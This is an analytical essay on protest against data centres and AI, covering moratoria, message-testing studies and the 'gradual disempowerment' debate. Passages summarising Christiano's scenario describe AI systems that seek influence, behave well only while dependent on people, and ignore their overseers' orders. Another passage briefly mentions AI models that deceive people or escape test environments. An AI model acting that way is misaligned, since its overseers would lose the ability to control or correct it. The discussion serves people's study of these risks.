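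In 2021 Meta proposed a data centre outside Zeewolde, a Dutch town of just over 22,000 people, that would have used at least twice as much electricity as the town. Officials had negotiated for two years without revealing the company's name, so residents had no named company to oppose. Once they knew, they organised a petition and put posters on the town hall, and activists occupied the council building days before the vote. The council approved the project anyway, but it still needed other permissions, which the campaigners could also fight. The national government soon paused new giant data centres, local elections strengthened the party that opposed this one, and the Dutch Senate blocked the sale of state-owned land that Meta needed. Meta gave up in July 2022.

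*The data center backlash that's uniting America* (Engelfried, 2026) describes how activists in Seattle held public discussions about data centres before anyone had announced a large one in the city. They first expected to help towns elsewhere in the state, but in April 2026 news broke that four companies wanted to build at least five data centres in Seattle itself. Residents sent the city council more than 96,000 emails, and by mid-June the city had a moratorium on new projects.

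Governments can also take decisions away from officials whom residents can reach. In Ireland, Apple abandoned a $1 billion data centre in 2018 after objectors took its approval to the Supreme Court. The government responded with a law that let large applications bypass local councils. In 2021 the grid operator imposed a pause on new data centres because it feared blackouts around Dublin. Waging Nonviolence points out that nobody had voted for this pause, so campaigners had no political victory to defend when it lapsed in December 2025. Data centres used 23 per cent of Ireland's electricity that year, up from 5 per cent a decade earlier.

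### What New York has paused

Reports differ on what New York has done, partly because there are two measures. Fortune (2026) reported that the state had blocked the construction of any new large data centre for up to a year. The order that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 14 July only pauses certain environmental permits from one state agency, as the law firm Foley & Lardner explains in *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). Projects can still go ahead if they need only local approval or if the agency had already accepted their applications as complete.

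The legislature had passed a stricter bill in June, which Casper (2026) summarises in *New York Assembly Approves One Year Pause on Large Data Centers*.

| | Executive Order 62 | Responsible Data Center Development Act |
|---|---|---|
| Status on 2 December 2026 | In force | Awaiting the governor's decision |
| Size of data centre | 50 megawatts or more | 20 megawatts or more |
| What stops | Discretionary state environmental permits | New permits for large data centres |
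| How long | Until the state finishes an environmental study, with no fixed deadline | One year |
| Other contents | Guidance for towns that negotiate payments from developers | New electricity and water rates, labour standards and renewable energy requirements |

The bill had not yet reached the governor in early December, according to Dalban (2026) in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough*. The law firm Hodgson Russ predicted in *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S* that she would probably veto it by the end of the year. New York's statewide moratorium therefore rests on an order rather than a law.

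The difference between 20 and 50 megawatts gives developers some leeway. In Orangetown, the company DataBank wants to add 15 megawatts to a site that would remain under 50, and its lawyer says the order doesn't apply. But the town's planning board voted unanimously for a deeper environmental review after months of public complaints, the Rockland County Business Journal reports.

Other states have been slower. Maine's governor vetoed an 18-month moratorium in April 2026. In Illinois, talks on a bill to regulate data centres' energy and water use broke down again in the autumn session. When reporters asked the sponsor which issues remained, she answered "everything", according to CBS News' *Data center inaction*. New York's pause also drew opposition from a plumbers' and pipefitters' union, which complained that it "kills good-paying union jobs", according to WAMC's *Hochul draws cheers, jeers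 over statewide data center moratorium* (2026).

### Which arguments move people

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, tested 11 arguments about AI's harms in a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults. Environmental harm was the best predictor of willingness to act, scoring 100 on the lab's index. Job losses, which people mention most often without prompting, scored 58, and human extinction came last at 14. More than a quarter of participants also signed a real petition for AI regulation, so the trial measured some action as well as opinion.

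Anger was the emotion most closely tied to action, ahead of fear and anxiety, as Gamson would have expected. But the lab experiment could randomise only the arguments, not the anger, and people already inclined to sign petitions may also get angry more easily.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk, which includes human extinction. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages and picked the most and least compelling. Jobs scored highest, children also did well, and existential risk came last overall. Even among 18- to 24-year-olds, existential risk came only fourth. This method is good for ranking messages, but it doesn't measure whether they persuade anyone to act.

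The studies seem to disagree about jobs, but the American test did not compare messages about jobs with messages about the environment. Its focus groups suggest why worry about work might not lead to protest. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The unemployed Americans Sharone studied similarly blamed themselves.

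Both teams wanted to help campaigners. In its funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors support projects, Social Change Lab promised evidence that AI safety campaigners could use immediately. The lab listed the Climate Emergency Fund among its recent donors, and that fund has put more than a third of its 2026 grants into groups organising around data centres and AI. An environmental argument came first in the lab's trial, which suits such a donor. The result may still be right, but somebody with no stake in it should repeat the trial. Trippenbach works for the Seismic Foundation, which also campaigns on AI risks. The finding that extinction warnings came last is easier to trust, because two different methods produced it in two countries and because Trippenbach and colleagues say such warnings did move them.

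### Elections and company offices

Candidates of both parties campaigned on AI in the American elections of November 2026. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, lists job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that people blamed on data centres among the campaign themes. In southern New Mexico the issue was Project Jupiter, a 1,400-acre data-centre campus that will serve Oracle and OpenAI. When a few state legislators proposed a statewide moratorium in July, colleagues told them it was "dead on arrival", according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026). Deb Haaland, the Democratic candidate for governor, adopted the idea in September. She won and has promised to order a pause on her first day in office.

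The issue's effect on votes is harder to measure. People had many reasons besides data centres to vote for or against Hochul, though NYPIRG, a New York campaign group, said her re-election "proves" that most New Yorkers oppose AI data centres. The newsletter Transformer judged, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), that AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that the industry's campaign groups did poorly, while groups in favour of AI safety did well. Politicians may respond to an issue that could make them lose an election, even if it hasn't yet done so.

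Other campaigners targeted the companies and the politicians they fund. In August 2026 police arrested young protesters at OpenAI's new lobbying office in Washington, and more than 300 people rallied outside the New York office of Palantir, whose software American immigration authorities use. Protesters in Hazleton, Pennsylvania, told their congressman to refuse money from technology billionaires such as Peter Thiel. *Elected Officials Are Facing a Reckoning Over Their Collusion with Big AI*, an In These Times article by two participants, reports more than 40 actions that month, including these, with a total turnout of more than a thousand, so most of the actions must have been small.

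Protesters can easily find OpenAI's office, but the company doesn't need their permission to operate. Campaigners may have spent so much of August on politicians because a congressman needs their votes. Ypsilanti, Michigan, shows the limits of local leverage. Residents there oppose a data centre that the University of Michigan is planning with Los Alamos National Laboratory for nuclear weapons research. The township paused large electrical works for six months, and the local water board said it would not supply data centres for up to a year, but the university confirmed that it would build.

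### Whether stopping a building changes anything else

A data centre is a substitute target for only some of its opponents. A farmer whose water it uses up is opposing the source of his grievance, while a bookkeeper who fears that AI will take her job is opposing a building that only represents the industry she fears. Gallup's respondents mostly gave reasons like the farmer's, but campaigners often combine both kinds. At a meeting reported in WRVO's *Speakers discuss AI data centers, battery-storage systems at Syracuse event* (2026), the state senator Rachel May complained about noise and cooling water, then said that data centres make the world's richest men richer while creating a technology "that is likely to put millions of people out of work".

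Blocking one data centre does little for the bookkeeper if the company builds it somewhere else. Suppose a developer has twenty suitable towns. If one refuses, the developer loses a few months and builds in another, which gets the noise instead. If eighteen refuse, the last two can demand a great deal, and the company may have to build less than it planned. Local campaigns that look futile individually could therefore affect the industry if enough towns refuse.

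Local victories may already be having a combined effect. Opposition stalled or defeated more than $150 billion of American projects in 2025, according to research by Data Center Watch that Engelfried cites. But that total includes delayed projects, which developers may still finish, and it doesn't show how many of the defeated ones moved to another town. In Ireland, data centres' share of electricity use more than quadrupled in a decade despite opponents' early victories. A company may also keep its site and change the design. In Uruguay, Google went ahead after agreeing to build a smaller data centre that didn't use water for cooling, which helped people who were short of water but didn't address concerns about AI.

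Even a complete halt to data centre construction would leave most automated decisions as they are. The formula that lowered English exam grades and the averaging behind Robodebt needed no giant data centre, and existing computers could keep scoring tenants. A halt would also not help people whose benefits depend on AI that assesses welfare eligibility. In Britain, the research institute NatCen found that the share of people concerned about this use of AI rose from 44 per cent in 2022/23 to 59 per cent in 2024/25, the sharpest rise among the six uses in the survey.

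A movement against data centres might still help that person later, because organisations can outlive the dispute that created them. *Climate activists take on a new foe* (Yoder, 2026) follows Saul Levin, who directed campaigns for the Green New Deal Network, a coalition that closed at the end of 2025. Levin had already started a group chat for opponents of data centres, and he turned to that campaign next. If experienced organisers can move from climate policy to data centres, some could later move to welfare software.

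There are signs of wider demands. El Diario NY reports in *Vecinos de Brooklyn piden a Hakeem Jeffries frenar la reforma* (2026) that campaigners protested on 19 November outside the Brooklyn office of Hakeem Jeffries, who is in line to lead the House of Representatives. They wanted him to stop a federal bill that they said would speed up permits and weaken New York's power to protect its water. They had a practical reason to look beyond their own state, because a local moratorium can't protect them against a change in federal law.

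Some opponents of data centres may also listen to arguments about other risks. In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious tested messages on conservative and liberal men and women. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with present problems such as jobs and data centres, moving on to AI models that deceive people or escape their test environments, and only then raising future catastrophes. This order worked with all four groups. But people who agree with a message in a focus group may not go on to join a second campaign.

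Success can also end a movement early. Nathan Small, a New Mexico legislator who backed Project Jupiter, now supports a moratorium while the state writes rules. He says he is responding to constituents' concerns about water and electricity prices. Micaela Lara Cadena, who proposed the moratorium when it was unpopular, thinks such late supporters are "co-opting those efforts to dilute them". If she is right, the state could adopt weak rules just as public pressure eases.

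The wider demands have so far mostly concerned data centres too, and the alliance may not last if they move on to other issues. A conservative from Humans First and a socialist from Seattle can both oppose a water permit, but they may want opposite things from a program that looks for welfare fraud.

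## Whether protest keeps its force when institutions need fewer people

Opponents of a data centre have some power over its developer because the developer needs a permit from their town. Workers similarly have power over employers, and soldiers over governments, because their work is needed. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could remove these needs little by little. People would then lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, even if nobody set out to take it from them.

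Protest could lose its force even if people knew whom to blame. Early in 2022, Canadian truckers who objected to a vaccine requirement for crossing the US border drove to Ottawa and blocked its centre for about three weeks. They knew which government they opposed, and their trucks were hard to ignore. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and one of the paper's authors, mentions them in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *David Duvenaud on why 'aligned AI' would still kill democracy* (2026). He expects that "no one will have big trucks", and that governments will find it easier to take away whatever else people use to cause disruption. A trucker who has lost his job to a self-driving truck could still stand outside parliament with a placard, but parliament would have less reason to care.

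### Why institutions have needed people

In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* (2025), Jan Kulveit argues that economies and states serve people mostly because people are extremely useful to them, so we should expect them to serve people less well once human thinking stops being useful.

Coffee is the paper's example of how this works in the economy. Farmers, drivers and baristas supply it because customers pay for it, and most customers can pay because somebody needs their work too. Pay for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent of American GDP for over a century. If AI did most of the work, much of that money would go elsewhere, and companies would have less reason to make what ordinary people want. People would also find it harder to steer the economy on purpose. A boycott hurts less when the boycotters have little to spend, and a company that nobody wants to work for could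 use AI instead.

Governments have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that Prussia began educating its people in the 1700s, even though the elite disliked the idea, because armies with muskets needed many trained men. He thinks this pressure could reverse once armies and tax revenues no longer depend on ordinary people.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that soldiers and police limit a government in two ways. A government can't treat them or their families too badly, because they might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. They can also refuse orders, as the Berkeley guardsman did when he threw down his weapon. Automated surveillance and weapons would weaken both limits. The paper adds that a state with advanced enough AI might predict unrest and stop it before it put pressure on the government. This is one of the more speculative parts of the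 argument, since revolutions have often surprised governments that had plenty of informers.

Competition drives the process. Suppose two insurers each employ 500 claims handlers, and one replaces its handlers with AI and cuts prices. The other may value its staff, but it will lose customers until it does the same or closes. Kulveit and colleagues expect countries to face similar pressure from rivals with automated armies and faster-growing economies. In their account, those displaced for resisting include company directors and heads of government as well as protesters.

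Kulveit and colleagues think that a loss of influence in the economy would spread to politics and culture. AI companies could spend some of their new wealth on lobbying and advertising, for example, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Kulveit and colleagues also think that using the state to repair the economy could leave people more exposed if the government stopped responding to them. If it taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on the government for their living, while the government would no longer depend on their taxes.

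The nearest existing examples are rentier states, which live mainly on oil or similar income. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, warns that governments should pass the tax before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. Saudi Arabia better supports a milder claim, that a government can keep people fairly comfortable without giving them much say. Duvenaud contrasts Saudi Arabia with Norway, which had a strong democratic government when it found oil and managed to share the money. Norway suggests that institutions can outlast the need that produced them, though the country still needs workers such as nurses and engineers.

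### Christiano's earlier scenario

Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge a debt to *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019), a blog post in which an AI safety researcher describes two ways of losing control. In the first, AI makes institutions much better at whatever they can measure. A police force that tries to reduce complaints, for instance, might first prevent crime but eventually find it easier to hide its failures and suppress the complaints. People would have a vague sense that something had gone wrong. Christiano expects "significant populist pushes for reform" but thinks they generally won't be well directed, and that countries that really slow down will fall behind economically and militarily.

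The second part of the post concerns AI systems that seek influence for themselves. These systems behave well only while they depend on people. Christiano imagines military leaders whose order is ignored. They try to respond through other institutions, but those no longer obey them either. In a later interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he compared advanced AI to 100 billion employees to whom people have delegated their work. People who wanted to take the work back would have no other workforce to turn to, and the AI itself could stop them.

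Christiano's scenario combines two problems that a protester could face separately: having no target and having no leverage. Reformers who don't know what has gone wrong have no target, but a newspaper investigation could help them find one. It would not help a general who has no leverage because nobody follows orders. Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with leverage, and argue that people could lose it even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

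### What a strike can still stop

Automation can reduce workers' leverage in a strike. Suppose a company has 1,000 workers and ships 100,000 parcels a day. It earns $5 on each parcel after every cost except wages, and it normally pays each worker $200 a day. All the workers strike, and the company uses robots and software for whatever part of their work these can do. Assume that the machines cost nothing extra to run.

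| Share of the struck work that machines can do | Parcels the strikers stop each day | Effect on the company's daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80,000 | Falls by $200,000 |
| 60% | 40,000 | No change |
| 95% | 5,000 | Rises by $175,000 |

When machines do 60 per cent of the work, a strike still stops two parcels in five, but the company saves as much in wages as it loses in sales ($200,000), so it can wait as long as it likes. The strikers lose most of their leverage long before machines can do everything. In the last row, the company would probably have dismissed most of the workers before they could strike.

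Real strikers would often do better than this. Machines cost money, and customers who get their parcels late may never come back. Some of the replacements may also be human for some time. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete directly against autonomous AI agents. A company might break the strike with 100 new recruits and good software, but the strikers can still ask those recruits not to cross the picket line.

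The most important simplification is treating the machines' 95 per cent share as 95,000 delivered parcels. The machines could instead do 19 of the 20 tasks that every parcel requires. If only people can load the vans, and 50 of the 1,000 workers do that job, those 50 can stop every parcel. Iran in 1978 is a real case of this kind. The Shah's government depended largely on oil revenue and needed few of its subjects to produce the oil, but when the oil workers went on strike, exports eventually stopped and the loss of income helped bring him down.

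When so few people hold the leverage, however, an employer can easily buy them off. The parcel company could double its loaders' pay for $10,000 a day, far less than a stoppage would cost. The other 950 workers would have to rely on the loaders' solidarity. Employees of AI companies may be in the loaders' position today. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) urges researchers to pay more attention to these employees and notes that they have a history of resistance, although it seems to have lessened in recent years.

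Workers whose tasks still need people could even gain leverage for a while. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise as automation begins, then collapse before machines can do everything. Duvenaud says he wouldn't be very scared of a government run by machines if people were still indispensable in some important roles. He fears a government, even a human one, that doesn't need people for anything.

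### Jedlička's objection

Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks such scenarios describe a society that slides towards catastrophe while almost everyone watches. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička objects that they include only feedback that makes matters worse. Kulveit and colleagues describe how companies grow rich from AI and lobby for more of it, but they say little about the voters and workers those companies would alarm.

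His first argument is that people react to what they believe is happening, and their reaction can have large effects whether or not the belief is true. If enough customers think a bank will fail and withdraw their money, it fails. Similarly, he writes that it matters less whether AI caused a company's lay-offs than "who or what the public comes to regard as responsible". A company that hired too many people might tell investors that AI has replaced the workers it laid off, because this sounds better than admitting a mistake. Its former staff would then have a reason to march against AI, even though AI had not replaced them.

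This point also complicates the strike example, because workers decide whether to strike based on what they think the software can do. If managers convince staff that it could replace 95 per cent of them, there may be no strike, even if the true figure is 20 per cent. A failed attempt to run the warehouse without people would make a strike more likely.

Jedlička's second argument is that disruption repeatedly leads people to organise. He cites the Luddites and the Swing rioters, as well as recent hunger strikes against AI development, attempts to poison training data and the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023. The writers stopped work for almost five months and won limits on how studios could use AI. He adds that the workers now at risk are often skilled professionals, who may organise more easily than earlier victims of machinery. He imagines that these workers could one day face a bloc of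 "AI-loyalists" whose jobs and incomes depend on the industry.

He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union may cushion job losses better than the United States, while the Chinese Communist Party can control both the technology and what people say about it. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which reactions to the expected arrival of advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development, which could prevent the loss of control that people fear.

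Some of this is unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss strikes, boycotts and revolution, propose regulation and taxes, and say that people can still intervene. But they treat opposition mainly as something that competition or an automated police force will overcome, and Jedlička is right that they say little about how opposition might begin, grow or win allies.

### Whether the precedents still apply

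Jedlička's precedents come from societies that needed their workers and soldiers. The farmers of 1830 still had to hire labourers for the harvest, and the government had to trust the troops it sent against the Luddites. The Hollywood studios needed writers in 2023 because AI could not yet produce scripts they wanted to film. These cases are good evidence that people resist when machines threaten their living, but weaker evidence that resistance will work against an employer who doesn't need them. Jedlička himself says the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived.

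Kulveit and colleagues have no close precedent either, since no country has ever been able to do without nearly all its people. Pensioners are a partial counterexample to their argument. Most no longer work, yet politicians in rich democracies are reluctant to cut their pensions. Pensioners vote in large numbers, and younger voters have reason to support pensions because they have parents and expect to grow old. This shows that usefulness to an employer isn't the only source of political power, though we can't tell from it how a government would treat a population in which hardly anyone worked.

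*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on the legal liability of AI agents, relies on this kind of power when it answers fears of disempowerment by saying that people will keep their rights to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Duvenaud doubts that these rights are secure. If 30 or 40 per cent of people had no job and depended on state payments, they could get richer only by persuading the government to pay their group more, so many might become full-time activists. Governments tolerate road blockades now partly because most people have to go to work the next day. He thinks a state that faced such protests constantly would restrict them or collapse, so more resistance could lead to less freedom. His argument answers the type of objection Jedlička makes, though he gave the interview before Jedlička's paper appeared.

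His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, was not convinced that competition between countries would be fierce enough to force a government into this. He argued that people would still have money and a strong interest in defending their rights. Duvenaud agreed that leaders who saw the danger early might coordinate to avoid it.

Tom Davidson, who has studied how AI could help a small group seize power, doubts that all humans would lose power if AI followed instructions. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he accepts that governments would have less incentive to serve citizens whose work had lost its value, but argues that somebody would still own the companies and command the state. He asks why the few dozen people in charge of the leading companies and countries would let competition take away their power if AI does what its owners want. He guesses that all humans losing power in this way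 is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

If Davidson is right, protesters would again have rulers to oppose, but these would be a few dozen people who might not need anything from them. He is more hopeful about timing, because a gradual change lets people see the problem and respond as it develops. That helps only if they respond while they still have some leverage. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* (2026) questions whether institutions respond to people well enough even now for such corrections to work. It also summarises a 2026 paper by Subramanyam Sahoo, who argues that people who increasingly delegate decisions to AI will lose the abilities they would need to resist.

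### What to watch for

Neither large protests nor calm in the next few years would settle the argument. Kulveit and colleagues don't deny that people would object, and Jedlička allows that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before a sudden revolt. Rising wages are also compatible with both views, since wages rise before they collapse in the *Gradual Disempowerment* model.

What protesters win would be more informative than how many turn out. Duvenaud makes a fairly specific forecast that politicians will promise to protect people from automation but have no workable way to slow it, and that voters will be frustrated each time. Christiano's prediction about countries that slow down is also testable. The other entries in the table are implications of each argument.

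| What to watch | If Kulveit and colleagues are right | If Jedlička is right |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes against automation | Unions win less as software learns their members' work | Some unions win lasting limits even where software could do the work |
| Politicians who promise to protect jobs | They get elected, but companies automate as fast as before | Their laws noticeably slow or redirect automation |
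| Countries that restrict AI | They fall behind and relax their rules | They keep different rules for years, and others may copy them |
| Local bans on data centres | Governments override them or companies build elsewhere | Opponents combine them into national limits |

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring labour's share of GDP, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and how much democratic procedures still influence results. A clear fall in labour's share would be notable after a century of stability, though it could have other causes. Some of the signs they have noticed are less informative, such as Albania's appointment of an AI system called Diella as a government minister, reported in Raymond Douglas's *Gradual disempowerment monthly roundup* (2025). Diella had been a chatbot that helped citizens use online services, and giving it a title doesn't mean that Albania needs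 fewer taxpayers or police officers. A month-long strike by government clerks that the public hardly noticed would be stronger evidence that a government needs fewer people.

The best comparison would be between two strikes by the same union over the same demand, several years apart, with software able to do more of the members' work by the second. If as many members join the second strike and hold out as long but win much less, the union will have lost leverage even though it still has an employer to strike against.
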